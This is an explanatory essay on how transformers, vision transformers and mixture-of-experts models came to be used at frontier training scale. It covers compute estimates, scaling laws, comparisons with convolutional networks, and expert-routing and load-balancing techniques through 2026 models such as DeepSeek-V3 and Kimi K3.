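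BERT-Large passed 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP sixteen months after the transformer paper, but Google trained its production translation models on far more text than the published model. OpenAI estimated that the production models used 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, 13 times as much as BERT-Large. That estimate includes a multiplier of about 32 for the extra text, though the true multiplier could be anywhere from 10 to 100.

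GPT-2 is a borderline case because OpenAI didn't publish its training compute. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 40 gigabytes of text, roughly 10 billion tokens, so one pass through the data took about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Eight passes would have brought the total within a factor of ten of the compute for Google's production models. RoBERTa-Large, Facebook's retrained version of BERT, is a clearer case. It took 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP by Brown and colleagues' count and 8.5 × 10²¹ in Epoch AI's data.

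| Endpoint | Lag from June 2017 | Why it might count |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 16 months | Exceeds Google's published 2016 run |
| GPT-2 | 20 months | Near Google's production models if it made eight or more passes |
| RoBERTa-Large | 25 months | Within a factor of ten of the production estimate |
| T5-11B | 28 months | Exceeds even the top of the production range |
| GPT-3 | 35 months | Largest run in any field, by OpenAI's estimates |

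T5 is the safest endpoint under the factor-of-ten rule because it qualifies regardless of what Google's production models used. The usual figure of three years is the time the transformer took to become the largest training run of any kind. GPT-3 is the right endpoint for that test, which is stricter than the one applied to LSTMs. It took at most 28 months, and possibly 16, for a laboratory to give the transformer a budget as large as the old design's.

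### What took the time

Before training transformers at frontier scale, developers needed a training method that justified the expense. Translation models learn from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and the public English-to-French dataset had only 36 million pairs. A model that predicts the next word can learn from any text, so a larger model always has more to learn from, and the same model is useful for many tasks. This approach to training a general language model dates from 2018, a year after the transformer.

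Plenty of text was already available. For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 2016 to 2019. Filtering reduced this to about 400 billion tokens, and training used less than half of them. OpenAI also used books, Wikipedia and pages that people had linked to, which it sampled more heavily because it judged them to be of higher quality.

Software was a harder constraint. GPT-3's weights fill about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the V100 chips that OpenAI used hold at most 32. Training needs several times more memory than the weights alone, because the chips also store intermediate results and a running record of recent adjustments to each weight. Ordinary parallel training gives each chip a full copy of the model and a different share of the text, so it fails beyond a few billion parameters. Megatron-LM divides each matrix multiplication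 among several chips, which exchange partial results at every layer. OpenAI combined this with putting different layers on different chips.

Training on thousands of chips also requires processing a lot of text between weight updates, because otherwise the chips spend too much time synchronising. The 2017 model processed about 50,000 tokens per update, counting both languages. GPT-3 processed 3.2 million, a number OpenAI chose by measuring how noisy the gradients were. One researcher in the 2021 discussion compared the work to a particle accelerator experiment, with separate teams for experiments, computing infrastructure and algorithms.

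Even with the software, a laboratory needed some assurance that a model ten times larger would be worth the money. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI provided it in January 2020, in the same paper that gave the counting rule for training compute. They trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, fell smoothly as a power of the compute used. This relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so a laboratory could fit the line to small models and extend it to predict the loss of a much larger one before training it.

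For the GPT-3 family, the fitted line is:

loss ≈ 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 10%. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a predicted loss of about 1.73. Brown and colleagues trained eight models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters to test the line. It held for another hundredfold increase in compute, with at most a slight departure.

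A power law for loss can't be used to predict which new abilities a lower loss will bring. The scaling laws gave reason to hope that GPT-3 would learn from examples, since loss correlates with performance on many tasks. The laws were also not specific to transformers, as researchers at Baidu had reported similar curves for recurrent language models in December 2017.

Kaplan's results also influenced how OpenAI allocated its compute, because they implied that a fixed amount was best used to train a larger model on less text. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 took about the same compute as RoBERTa-Large, but it was more than seven times as large and was trained on less than a sixth as many tokens. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that large models needed far more text than OpenAI had given them. The rule OpenAI relied on when it committed to GPT-3 had predicted the model's loss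 well but got the balance between size and data wrong.

Unlike OpenAI, the critics whom Brown and colleagues quote took Turing-NLG's 1.5-point gain on the LAMBADA test as evidence that expanding hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 scored 76% on the test without examples in the prompt and 86% with them, compared with 68% for Turing-NLG. About 43% of the test passages overlapped with GPT-3's training text, but it scored nearly the same on the others.

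### Whether hardware was the limit

Before it published the transformer paper in 2017, Google had already run a project that used far more compute than the transformer needed. In November 2016 Google Brain, where several of the transformer's inventors worked, published an automated search for network designs that took 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP on 800 GPUs, according to Epoch AI. That was about 300 times the compute used to train the transformer and four times that used to train BERT-Large. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, used about half as much compute as GPT-3, by OpenAI's estimate. Nvidia announced the V100 chip in May 2017, a month before the transformer paper.

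These comparisons overstate what anyone could have done with a language model in 2017. The design search trained 12,800 small networks separately, and most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into games it played against itself, which different chips can play independently. Training a single huge language model requires fast connections between chips, as well as software to coordinate them. The hardware existed, but some of what was needed to train one model on it did not. OpenAI's 2018 analysis attributed the growth in the largest runs mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them, and less to faster chips.

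The post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* puts GPT-3's cost between $5 million and $12 million, a modest sum for a large company. It also notes that the compute used in the largest training run in any field less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Progress in language models during those years owed a lot to using amounts of compute that other fields had already reached.

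The best-known argument that people were the bottleneck is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern published in 2020 in response to GPT-3. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers find a design that scales, such as self-attention, they can train ever larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to predict varied data well. Gwern argues that OpenAI's leaders believed this and bet the laboratory on it, while Google Brain was too focused on products to do the same and DeepMind believed that it first had to invent the right algorithms piece by piece. Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, as saying that the ideas already existed, but that the field had lacked labelled data, compute and the "conviction" that combining them would work.

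Gwern suggests that recurrent networks would probably have worked too, and that the transformer mostly provided efficiency. If so, the delay had less to do with the architecture than with the decision to spend money on scale. Baidu's results give this some support, but nobody has trained an LSTM at GPT-3's scale. Gwern concedes that training one would have cost much more and been harder to split across machines. That may have made it impractical for a laboratory with a limited budget.

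Gwern's essay is better evidence of what OpenAI did than of why others held back. Gwern was an outside observer, and Google's T5 had used about a tenth of GPT-3's compute seven months earlier, which suggests Google was interested in scale. The essay also overstates GPT-3's improvement on its predecessor. It reports that the loss halved, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second in nats, a unit about 1.44 times larger. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter.

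OpenAI also treated compute as scarce. According to Gwern, it had changed its corporate form to raise money for scaling, and it trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided. A bug left some test questions in the training data, but Brown and colleagues judged retraining too expensive. The chips needed for GPT-3 existed well before 2020, but OpenAI could pay for the full run only once. Other laboratories, some with much larger budgets, trained models of similar size after GPT-3 showed that the expense was worthwhile.

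## Vision transformers and convolutional networks in computer vision

From 2017 to 2020, transformers were used mainly for language, and convolutional networks still dominated computer vision. In October 2020 a team at Google published the Vision Transformer (ViT), a language transformer applied to images with almost no changes. Its largest model was already frontier-scale for the field, so its lag was zero by the factor-of-ten rule. It's less clear that transformers prevailed because they were the better architecture, since convolutional networks later matched them on similar training budgets.

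### Pictures as sequences

If a transformer treated every pixel of a 224 × 224 image as a token, it would have 50,176 tokens, and each attention layer would score about 2.5 billion pairs. From 2018, researchers tried to avoid this by letting each pixel attend only to its neighbours, or only to its own row and column. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, rebuilt one of the row-and-column designs and matched its published accuracy, but it ran too slowly on Google's TPU chips to use in their large experiments.

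Their own method cuts the picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A picture of H × W pixels, cut into patches P pixels wide, gives N = HW / P² tokens. With 16-pixel patches, a 224 × 224 picture becomes 196 tokens, and attention has to score only about 38,000 pairs. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned matrix E turns into a vector. The input to the first layer is:

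z₀ = [x_class; x₁E; x₂E; … ; x_N E] + E_pos

Here x₁ to x_N are the patches, and E_pos is a learned code for each position. The extra token x_class collects information from the patches, and the network classifies the picture from that token's final state. Everything after this step is a standard transformer.

A convolutional network has built-in assumptions about images, such as that neighbouring pixels are related. ViT has to learn nearly all of this from examples. Even its position codes only number the patches in reading order, and codes that gave each patch a row and a column worked no better.

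### The effect of more data

When Dosovitskiy's team trained ViT only on ImageNet, it scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size (ResNets were the standard convolutional networks of the time). The ranking changed with more pretraining data:

| Pretraining images | ViT-B/16 (86 million parameters) | ViT-L/16 (307 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 77.9% | 76.5% |
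| 14 million (ImageNet-21k) | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 303 million (JFT-300M) | 84.2% | 87.1% |

The figures are accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, and the number after the slash in a model's name is the patch width. On the smallest dataset, the larger model did worse than the smaller one because it overfitted. JFT-300M is a private Google collection, so few researchers outside the company could have run the experiment that showed ViT ahead of convolutional networks.

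The largest model, ViT-H/14, has 632 million parameters and scored 88.55% on ImageNet. BiT-L, a large ResNet pretrained on the same images, scored 87.54%. The previous record holder, a convolutional network called Noisy Student, scored 88.4–88.5%, nearly the same as ViT-H/14. But ViT-H/14 took only 2,500 TPU core-days to pretrain, against 9,900 for BiT-L and 12,300 for Noisy Student.

Training schedules and optimisers also affect how much compute a model needs, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues ran a controlled comparison too. ViT needed a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same accuracy. For example, ViT-L/16 reached 87.1% with 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, while the largest ResNet needed 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach 87.2%.

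### From ViT-H to ViT-22B

In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained models with up to nearly two billion parameters on up to three billion images. Error fell as a power of compute over more than two orders of magnitude, much as it had for language models. But the largest models began to do worse than this trend predicted, and the fitted curve levels off above zero error. The best model, ViT-G/14, set an ImageNet accuracy record of 90.45%.

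In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues trained a model twelve times larger. At around 8 billion parameters, training failed after a few thousand steps because some attention scores grew so large that each token attended almost entirely to one other. Normalising the queries and keys before multiplying them fixed this. The team also took two changes from PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, including running the attention and feed-forward steps in parallel.

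ViT-22B trained for 177,000 steps on batches of about 65,000 images, with 256 tokens per image:

6 × (21.7 × 10⁹) × 256 × 65,000 × 177,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The table compares each step with the largest language model that Epoch AI lists for the same date.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Largest language model (FLOP) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | October 2020 | 632 million | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 74-fold |
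| ViT-G/14 | June 2021 | 1.8 billion | roughly 5 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | about 6-fold |
| ViT-22B | February 2023 | 21.7 billion | 3.8 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ (Minerva) | 7-fold |

The ViT-G/14 figure is the least certain. It assumes that its chips, which ran for more than 500,000 core-hours, averaged half their peak speed.

ViT-22B passed GPT-3's training compute 33 months after GPT-3 came out. A month later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which used about 55 times as much training compute as ViT-22B. According to Epoch AI, the largest vision and language runs were about the same size before 2020, but standalone vision models have lagged behind since then. The largest models that handle images are now multimodal systems such as GPT-4 and Gemini.

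Making the encoder (the part of a system that turns a picture into vectors) bigger was also bringing smaller gains. With its weights frozen and only a simple classifier trained on top, ViT-22B scored 89.5% on ImageNet, against 89.0% for ViT-G/14. The gap was wider on ObjectNet, a harder set of photographs, where ViT-22B scored 74.3% and ViT-G/14 scored 69.6%.

More recent encoders are smaller. Meta's encoder in *DINOv3* (2025) has about 7 billion parameters and, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), was trained on 1.7 billion Instagram images. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) lists EVA-CLIP at 8.2 billion and InternViT at 5.5 billion.

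### Whether transformers were better

*CoAtNet* (2021) reports that NFNet-F4+, a convolutional network, reached 89.2% ImageNet accuracy after pretraining on JFT-300M for 1,860 core-days. It scored higher than ViT-H/14 pretrained on the same images and used about a quarter less chip time, an early sign that convolution was still competitive. The ResNets that ViT had beaten were a weak baseline because their design dated from 2015.

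In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) tested how much of the gap came from attention. They started with a ResNet-50, which scores 76.1% on ImageNet, and changed it step by step to resemble Swin, a 2021 transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image. They never added attention. Training the unchanged ResNet-50 with the methods used for vision transformers raised its score to 78.8%.

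Most of the design changes helped a little. Giving each channel its own convolution and widening the network added 1.0 point, enlarging the convolution grids from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 added 0.7, and removing most of the activation functions added 0.7. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, scored 82.0%, against 81.3% for a Swin model that used the same amount of computation. Nearly half of the total gain came from training methods.

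The transformer's weakness on small datasets was also partly a training problem. A transformer the size of ViT-B reached 81.8% accuracy on ImageNet when trained only on that dataset with a later recipe called DeiT. ConvNeXt also stayed slightly ahead of Swin in object detection, and its largest version, pretrained on 14 million images, reached 87.8% on ImageNet. ViT-G/14 had about 200 times as much data, so Liu and colleagues couldn't rule out that transformers pull ahead at larger scale.

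In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind pretrained a range of NFNet convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images, with budgets from 400 to 110,000 TPU v4 core-hours. As compute increased, error on held-out images fell along a straight line on logarithmic scales, as it does for transformers. They then fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet and compared them with published vision transformers.

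| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | TPU v4 core-hours | TPU v3 core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 | 250,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 | over 500,000 |

Adding a data-augmentation method during fine-tuning raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. Smith and colleagues found no strong evidence that pretrained vision transformers beat pretrained convolutional networks in a fair comparison.

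The comparison has some weaknesses. The transformers were trained on a slightly smaller version of the dataset, and the team didn't retrain them. The transformers' core-hours on the v4 chip are estimates, though Lucas Beyer, a co-author of the ViT paper, supplied the training speeds. The team had optimised the NFNets for the v4 chip. On the older v3 chip, the NFNet would have needed more core-hours than two of the three transformers (the paper gives its figure as "250", which must mean 250,000).

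ImageNet is also a poor test at this level. ViT-G/14 used more than twice the compute of the others and gained less than 0.3 points, so ImageNet scores could easily hide a real difference between the architectures. No one has published a convolutional network trained with as much compute as ViT-22B, which used at least seven times as much as the largest NFNet. The study is good evidence against a large transformer advantage up to about 10²² FLOP, but not beyond that.

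### What current models use

Transformers displaced convolutional networks in the vision parts of large multimodal models, at least in those whose designs are public. A typical model passes a picture through a pretrained vision encoder and feeds the resulting vectors to a language model. According to *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses SigLIP 2 vision transformers with 300 or 400 million parameters. InternVL3.5 uses a 300-million-parameter transformer in its smaller versions and a 6-billion-parameter one in its two largest.

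Qwen3-VL's larger encoder is less than one-fiftieth the size of ViT-22B. One reason may be that bigger encoders don't help much. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder did about as well as a 1.7-billion-parameter one at every training budget.

Some developers have dropped the visual encoder. Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified feeds image patches directly into the language model, which has to learn to process images from scratch. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained 11 sizes of language model with and without a SigLIP 2 encoder. The two kinds did equally well on text. On data that mixed images and text, the models without an encoder needed about 1.6 times as much compute to match the others at the largest budget, but the gap was narrowing.

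Chen and colleagues extend the fitted curves and predict that the gap will close at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, far less than the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP used for recent flagship models. The predicted point is beyond the range they measured, and they expect the crossover to come much later for captioning and reading text in images.

Convolution is still used in smaller roles. ViT's first step is a convolution with a stride equal to the patch width, because it applies the same matrix to every patch. The encoder-based models in Chen's study also used a convolutional layer to pass the encoder's output to the language model.

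Convolutional networks are still common where models have to be small. Meta trained the large DINOv3 model as a transformer, then used it to train smaller networks, including both ConvNeXts and transformers. *UltraBench 2* tested two of these ConvNeXts, with 89 and 198 million parameters, alongside the transformer versions on ultrasound images. Convolutional encoders are rarer in multimodal models. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranked one ConvNeXt 146th.

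### Why the change was so fast

ViT-H/14 used about a fifth of the chip time of Noisy Student, the vision model that used the most in the 2020 comparison, so it is well within the factor of ten. Its paper, parity and frontier dates are all October 2020. Vision transformers were adopted within about two years, since by January 2022 Liu's team wrote that they had "quickly superseded" convolutional networks as the best image classifiers.

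The lag could arguably be counted from an earlier paper. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi had already applied full self-attention to 2 × 2-pixel patches in a paper for a 2020 conference, but patches that small limited the method to low-resolution images. Starting from their paper would make the lag about a year at most. Counting from the original transformer paper gives 40 months, which is a fairer measure of how long the idea took to move from language to vision.

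By 2020, language researchers had done most of the development work that vision transformers needed. Dosovitskiy's team copied the sizes of ViT-Base and ViT-Large from BERT and could use fast transformer code written for text "almost out of the box". One member of the team, Jakob Uszkoreit, had also worked on the original transformer. Google already had the 300 million labelled images used for training, and its researchers were using more chip time on convolutional networks than ViT needed, so trying the new design did not require approval for a larger budget.

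Transformers probably also kept their lead after convolutional networks had matched their accuracy because language models use the same architecture. Smith and colleagues mention the practical advantage that a developer can use similar components for several kinds of data. A laboratory that trains large language models already has the software and engineers to train a vision transformer. It would have to maintain separate tools for a convolutional network, and there was little reason to do so for about the same accuracy.

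## Mixture-of-experts models: from a 1991 idea to the largest language models

Unlike vision transformers, mixture-of-experts models took a long time to reach frontier scale. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published the idea in 1991, and Google adapted it to save computation in 2017. The first clearly frontier-scale run came in December 2021, 30 years after the original paper and just under five years after the 2017 version.

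### The 1991 idea

A single network trained on several subtasks learns slowly, because adjusting its weights for one subtask disturbs what it has learned about the others. To address this, Jacobs and his colleagues trained several small networks, the experts, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, together with a gating network that set how much weight each expert received for a given input. An expert that did slightly better on one kind of input received more of the training signal for it and specialised further. On a small test with four vowel sounds, the mixtures needed about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks.

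In the 1991 design, the mixture was the whole model, and dividing the task among experts saved no computation because every expert processed every training example. In 2013, David Eigen, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Ilya Sutskever used mixtures as layers inside a deeper network and suggested that such a network could skip most of its experts. They tested their design only on handwritten digits and speech sounds.

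### How a modern model routes a token

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built a layer that does skip most of its experts. Hinton was one of the co-authors. Each expert is a small feed-forward network, and the layer processes each token, represented by a vector x, in four steps:

1. The router multiplies x by a learned vector wᵢ for each expert i, which gives a score sᵢ = wᵢ · x. During training it also adds some random noise.
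2. It keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest.
3. A softmax turns the remaining scores into weights gᵢ.
4. Only the chosen experts run, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of their outputs: y = Σᵢ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x).

If four experts score 3, 1, 2 and −1 and k is 2, the router picks the experts with scores of 3 and 2 and weights them 0.73 and 0.27. The other two are not run for this token. Adding experts gives the model more parameters but barely changes the amount of computation per token.

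Without a correction, the router soon sends almost everything to a few experts. The experts it favours early on get more training, which makes them better, so it favours them more. Shazeer and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training loss. They added up each expert's weights over a batch of tokens to get its "importance", and then penalised differences between experts:

balancing loss = w × (standard deviation of importance / mean importance)²

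Here w is a small constant. A similar penalty evens out the number of tokens each expert receives, since one expert could get a few tokens with large weights while another gets many with small ones. In a test with 256 experts and no penalties, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load. Adding both penalties reduced this to 1.14 times and lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 39.8 to 35.6.

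### From LSTMs to trillion-parameter transformers

The 2017 models placed the expert layer between LSTM layers, since the transformer paper came out five months later. On a news-text benchmark, a model with 4.3 billion parameters slightly beat the best published LSTM after the same number of passes through the data, using about 6% of the arithmetic per word. In English-to-French translation, a model with 8.7 billion parameters scored 40.6 BLEU, against 39.2 for Google's 2016 LSTM system, while using 40% of the arithmetic. On a 100-billion-word dataset, results improved up to 65,536 experts but got worse at 131,072.

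In 2018, a Google software library made it possible to put expert layers inside a transformer, but no language results came with it. The first large demonstration was the translation model in *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which replaced every other feed-forward step of a transformer with an expert layer and sent each token to at most two experts. The largest version had 600 billion parameters and translated 100 languages into English. It trained in four days on 2,048 TPU cores, or 22 core-years. A dense transformer (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 2.3 billion parameters took 235.5 core-years and translated less well. Some of this tenfold difference may come from software, because the dense model used an older system for splitting its layers across chips.

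Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, simplified the method by sending each token to a single expert. Shazeer and colleagues had expected this to fail because they thought the router could only learn by comparing at least two experts. It worked about as well as the earlier method and needed less communication between chips. A small Switch model took a seventh of the time to reach the same loss as a dense T5 model that used the same amount of arithmetic per token. It was 2.5 times faster than a larger, stronger dense model.

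The largest model, Switch-C, had 1.6 trillion parameters and reached a given loss four times faster than T5-11B. Switch-XXL had only 395 billion parameters, but it did about seven times as much arithmetic per sequence and predicted text better than Switch-C after the same number of training steps.

*GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used much bigger experts. The model had 64 experts in each expert layer and used two for each token, so 96.6 billion of its 1.2 trillion parameters were active. On 29 language tests, it averaged 62.7 without examples in the prompt and 68.1 with several, compared with 56.9 and 65.2 for GPT-3.

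| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | June 2020 | 600 billion | 1.5 billion | about a tenth of the chip time of a weaker dense model |
| Switch-C | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 1.5 billion | four times faster than T5-11B to the same loss |
| GLaM | December 2021 | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | about half of GPT-3's arithmetic per token |

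Du and colleagues also report that GLaM matched GPT-3 after 280 billion training tokens, with a sixth of the energy. Only part of this saving came from the architecture. By the usual counting rule, 280 billion tokens took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, half of GPT-3's total. The remaining factor of three came from newer chips and better software. GLaM also had better-filtered training text, so the comparison with GPT-3 somewhat overstates the benefit of the architecture. The team's dense models, trained on the same data, are a fairer baseline. For the same amount of computation, the mixture-of-experts models beat them on text-generation tasks, but on language-understanding tasks they did so only at larger sizes.

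### Frontier use

GLaM trained on 600 billion tokens in total:

6 × (96.6 × 10⁹) × (600 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP

The largest language model at the time was Megatron-Turing NLG, a dense model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters. It trained on about 270 billion tokens, so training took roughly 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. GLaM's training compute was well within a factor of ten of that.

GLaM was a research model, and it's harder to say when mixture of experts reached the main commercial systems. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and declined to describe its architecture or size. That summer, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 16 experts of roughly 111 billion each, with two active per token. SemiAnalysis also reported that the model had trained on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI has never confirmed these figures. They imply about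 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵, but the agreement is weak support for the report because Epoch AI's estimate may depend on the same leak.

In December 2023 the French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B with downloadable weights, so outsiders could test the design. Each of its layers has eight experts and uses two per token. The model has 46.7 billion parameters, not the 56 billion its name suggests, because the experts share the attention layers. It uses 12.9 billion parameters per token, and Mistral reported that it matched or beat Meta's dense Llama 2 70B on most benchmarks. Mistral didn't publish the training compute, so Mixtral can't show when mixture-of-experts models reached frontier scale.

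In February 2024, Google gave the first official confirmation that a flagship model used a mixture-of-experts architecture when it announced Gemini 1.5. It said that Gemini 1.5 Pro performed about as well as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest earlier model, while using less compute. It gave no parameter counts.

Developers of open-weight models have published more, and their models have become sparser as they have grown:

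| Model | Developer | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI | December 2023 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
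| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.78 trillion | 104.2 billion | 3.7% |

Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, sends each token to 16 of 896 experts. These figures come from *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a summary of the company's own report.

Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, but its training run was not frontier-scale. It trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in the same month, used more than 150 times as much compute as Kimi K2.

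### What the design saves per token

In DeepSeek-V3, the savings come from the 58 of its 61 layers that have experts. Each of these layers has 256 routed experts and one shared expert. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 weights, or about 44 million parameters in total.

- All experts: 58 × 257 × 44 million ≈ 656 billion parameters
- Experts active for one token: 58 × 9 × 44 million ≈ 23 billion
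- Everything else (attention, the first three layers and the word tables): about 14 billion, always active

The model has about 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, a forward pass takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token.

The saving is best measured against a dense model of similar quality. Llama 3.1-405B needs about 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, eleven times as much as DeepSeek-V3, and it scored lower on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. But DeepSeek-V3 also has other improvements, so the elevenfold gap can't be attributed entirely to its mixture-of-experts design.

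The Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi, ran a more controlled test in *K2-Horizon* (2026). It trained a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion, of which about 4.7 billion were active, on the same 22 trillion tokens. The sparse model used a seventh of the arithmetic per token and matched the dense one or came within a few points of it on every benchmark. It also used experts inside its attention layers, which most models don't, so this isn't a pure test of the standard design either. Still, that much less arithmetic for a small loss in quality is a large gain from a change that modifies little of the transformer.

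### What delayed it

Google had a working mixture-of-experts model in January 2017, and it already saved a lot of arithmetic. Several problems made the design hard to use at scale, and researchers solved them at different times.

**Uneven load.** The balancing loss of 2017 evened out the experts on average, but a single batch could still overload one of them. Lepikhin and colleagues gave each expert a fixed capacity, and Fedus and colleagues wrote the rule as:

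capacity = (tokens in batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 4,096 tokens, 64 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert accepts up to 80 tokens. Excess tokens skip the layer and go on to the next one unchanged. A higher factor means fewer skipped tokens but more wasted memory and computation. In Fedus and colleagues' experiments, usually under 1% of tokens skipped the layer.

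The drawback of the balancing loss is that it pushes the router to send some tokens to less suitable experts. DeepSeek mostly replaced this loss with a bias bᵢ for each expert. The router picks the eight experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, but weights their outputs using the original scores sᵢ. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by a fixed amount and raises the bias of underused ones. For example, if an overloaded expert scores 0.60 and an underused one scores 0.58, a bias of −0.03 on the overloaded expert sends the token to the underused one.

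DeepSeek-V3 skipped no tokens in training, and DeepSeek reports better performance than with a balancing loss alone. It still used a balancing loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text, but with a coefficient a hundred times smaller than Switch Transformer's. Kimi K3 calculates the biases directly from the distribution of router scores, which responds to load changes faster than adjusting them in fixed steps.

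Mixture-of-experts training can be unstable because a tiny change in a router score can send a token to a different expert, and rounding errors make this worse. Training Switch models entirely in bfloat16, a fast 16-bit number format, failed. Fedus and colleagues kept training stable at almost the full 16-bit speed by using 32-bit numbers only inside the router. They also made the initial weights smaller, which greatly reduced the variation between runs.

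Switch-XXL was still sometimes unstable, and the team didn't train it to the end. The GLaM team handled instability by skipping faulty updates and restarting from an earlier saved copy when the loss jumped. In 2022 a Google group that included Zoph and Fedus added a penalty on large router scores, which made training much more stable. Later, DeepSeek-V3 trained from start to finish without restarting from an earlier copy, even though most of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, with a more precise format for the router.

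The experts are spread over many chips, so each token's vector has to travel to its experts and back. Shazeer and colleagues noted that a GPU can calculate thousands of times faster than it can exchange data, so they made each expert large enough to keep the chip busy. They also kept only one copy of each expert and pooled the tokens from all the chips, because a single chip's tokens would be too few for each expert to run efficiently. A chip with 1,024 tokens that used 4 of 256 experts per token would give each expert an average of only 16 tokens, while 32 such chips together would give each expert 512.

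GShard automated splitting a model across thousands of chips, which programmers had previously done by hand for each design. Switch Transformer then reduced communication between chips by sending each token to only one expert.

DeepSeek instead used many small experts. Choosing 2 of 64 experts, as GLaM does, allows 2,016 combinations per layer, whereas choosing 8 of 256 allows about 4 × 10¹⁴. Smaller experts can specialise more narrowly, and the shared expert holds knowledge used for every token, so the others don't each have to learn it. In January 2024 DeepSeek reported that a model of this type matched Llama 2 7B with about 40% of the computation.

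This improved quality but increased data traffic between chips. In DeepSeek-V3, communication would have taken about as long as computation. To reduce the delay, DeepSeek scheduled two streams of work at once, so that a chip calculates for one while it exchanges data for the other. It also limited each token to experts on at most four of the eight machines that hold them. Data transfer still occupies 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, which leaves fewer for arithmetic.

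A mixture-of-experts model has to keep idle experts in memory in case the next token needs them. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes, so it needs at least nine H800 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A dense model with 37 billion parameters, the number DeepSeek-V3 uses per token, would fit on one. Du and colleagues warned that this memory requirement makes serving expensive, especially when there are few users.

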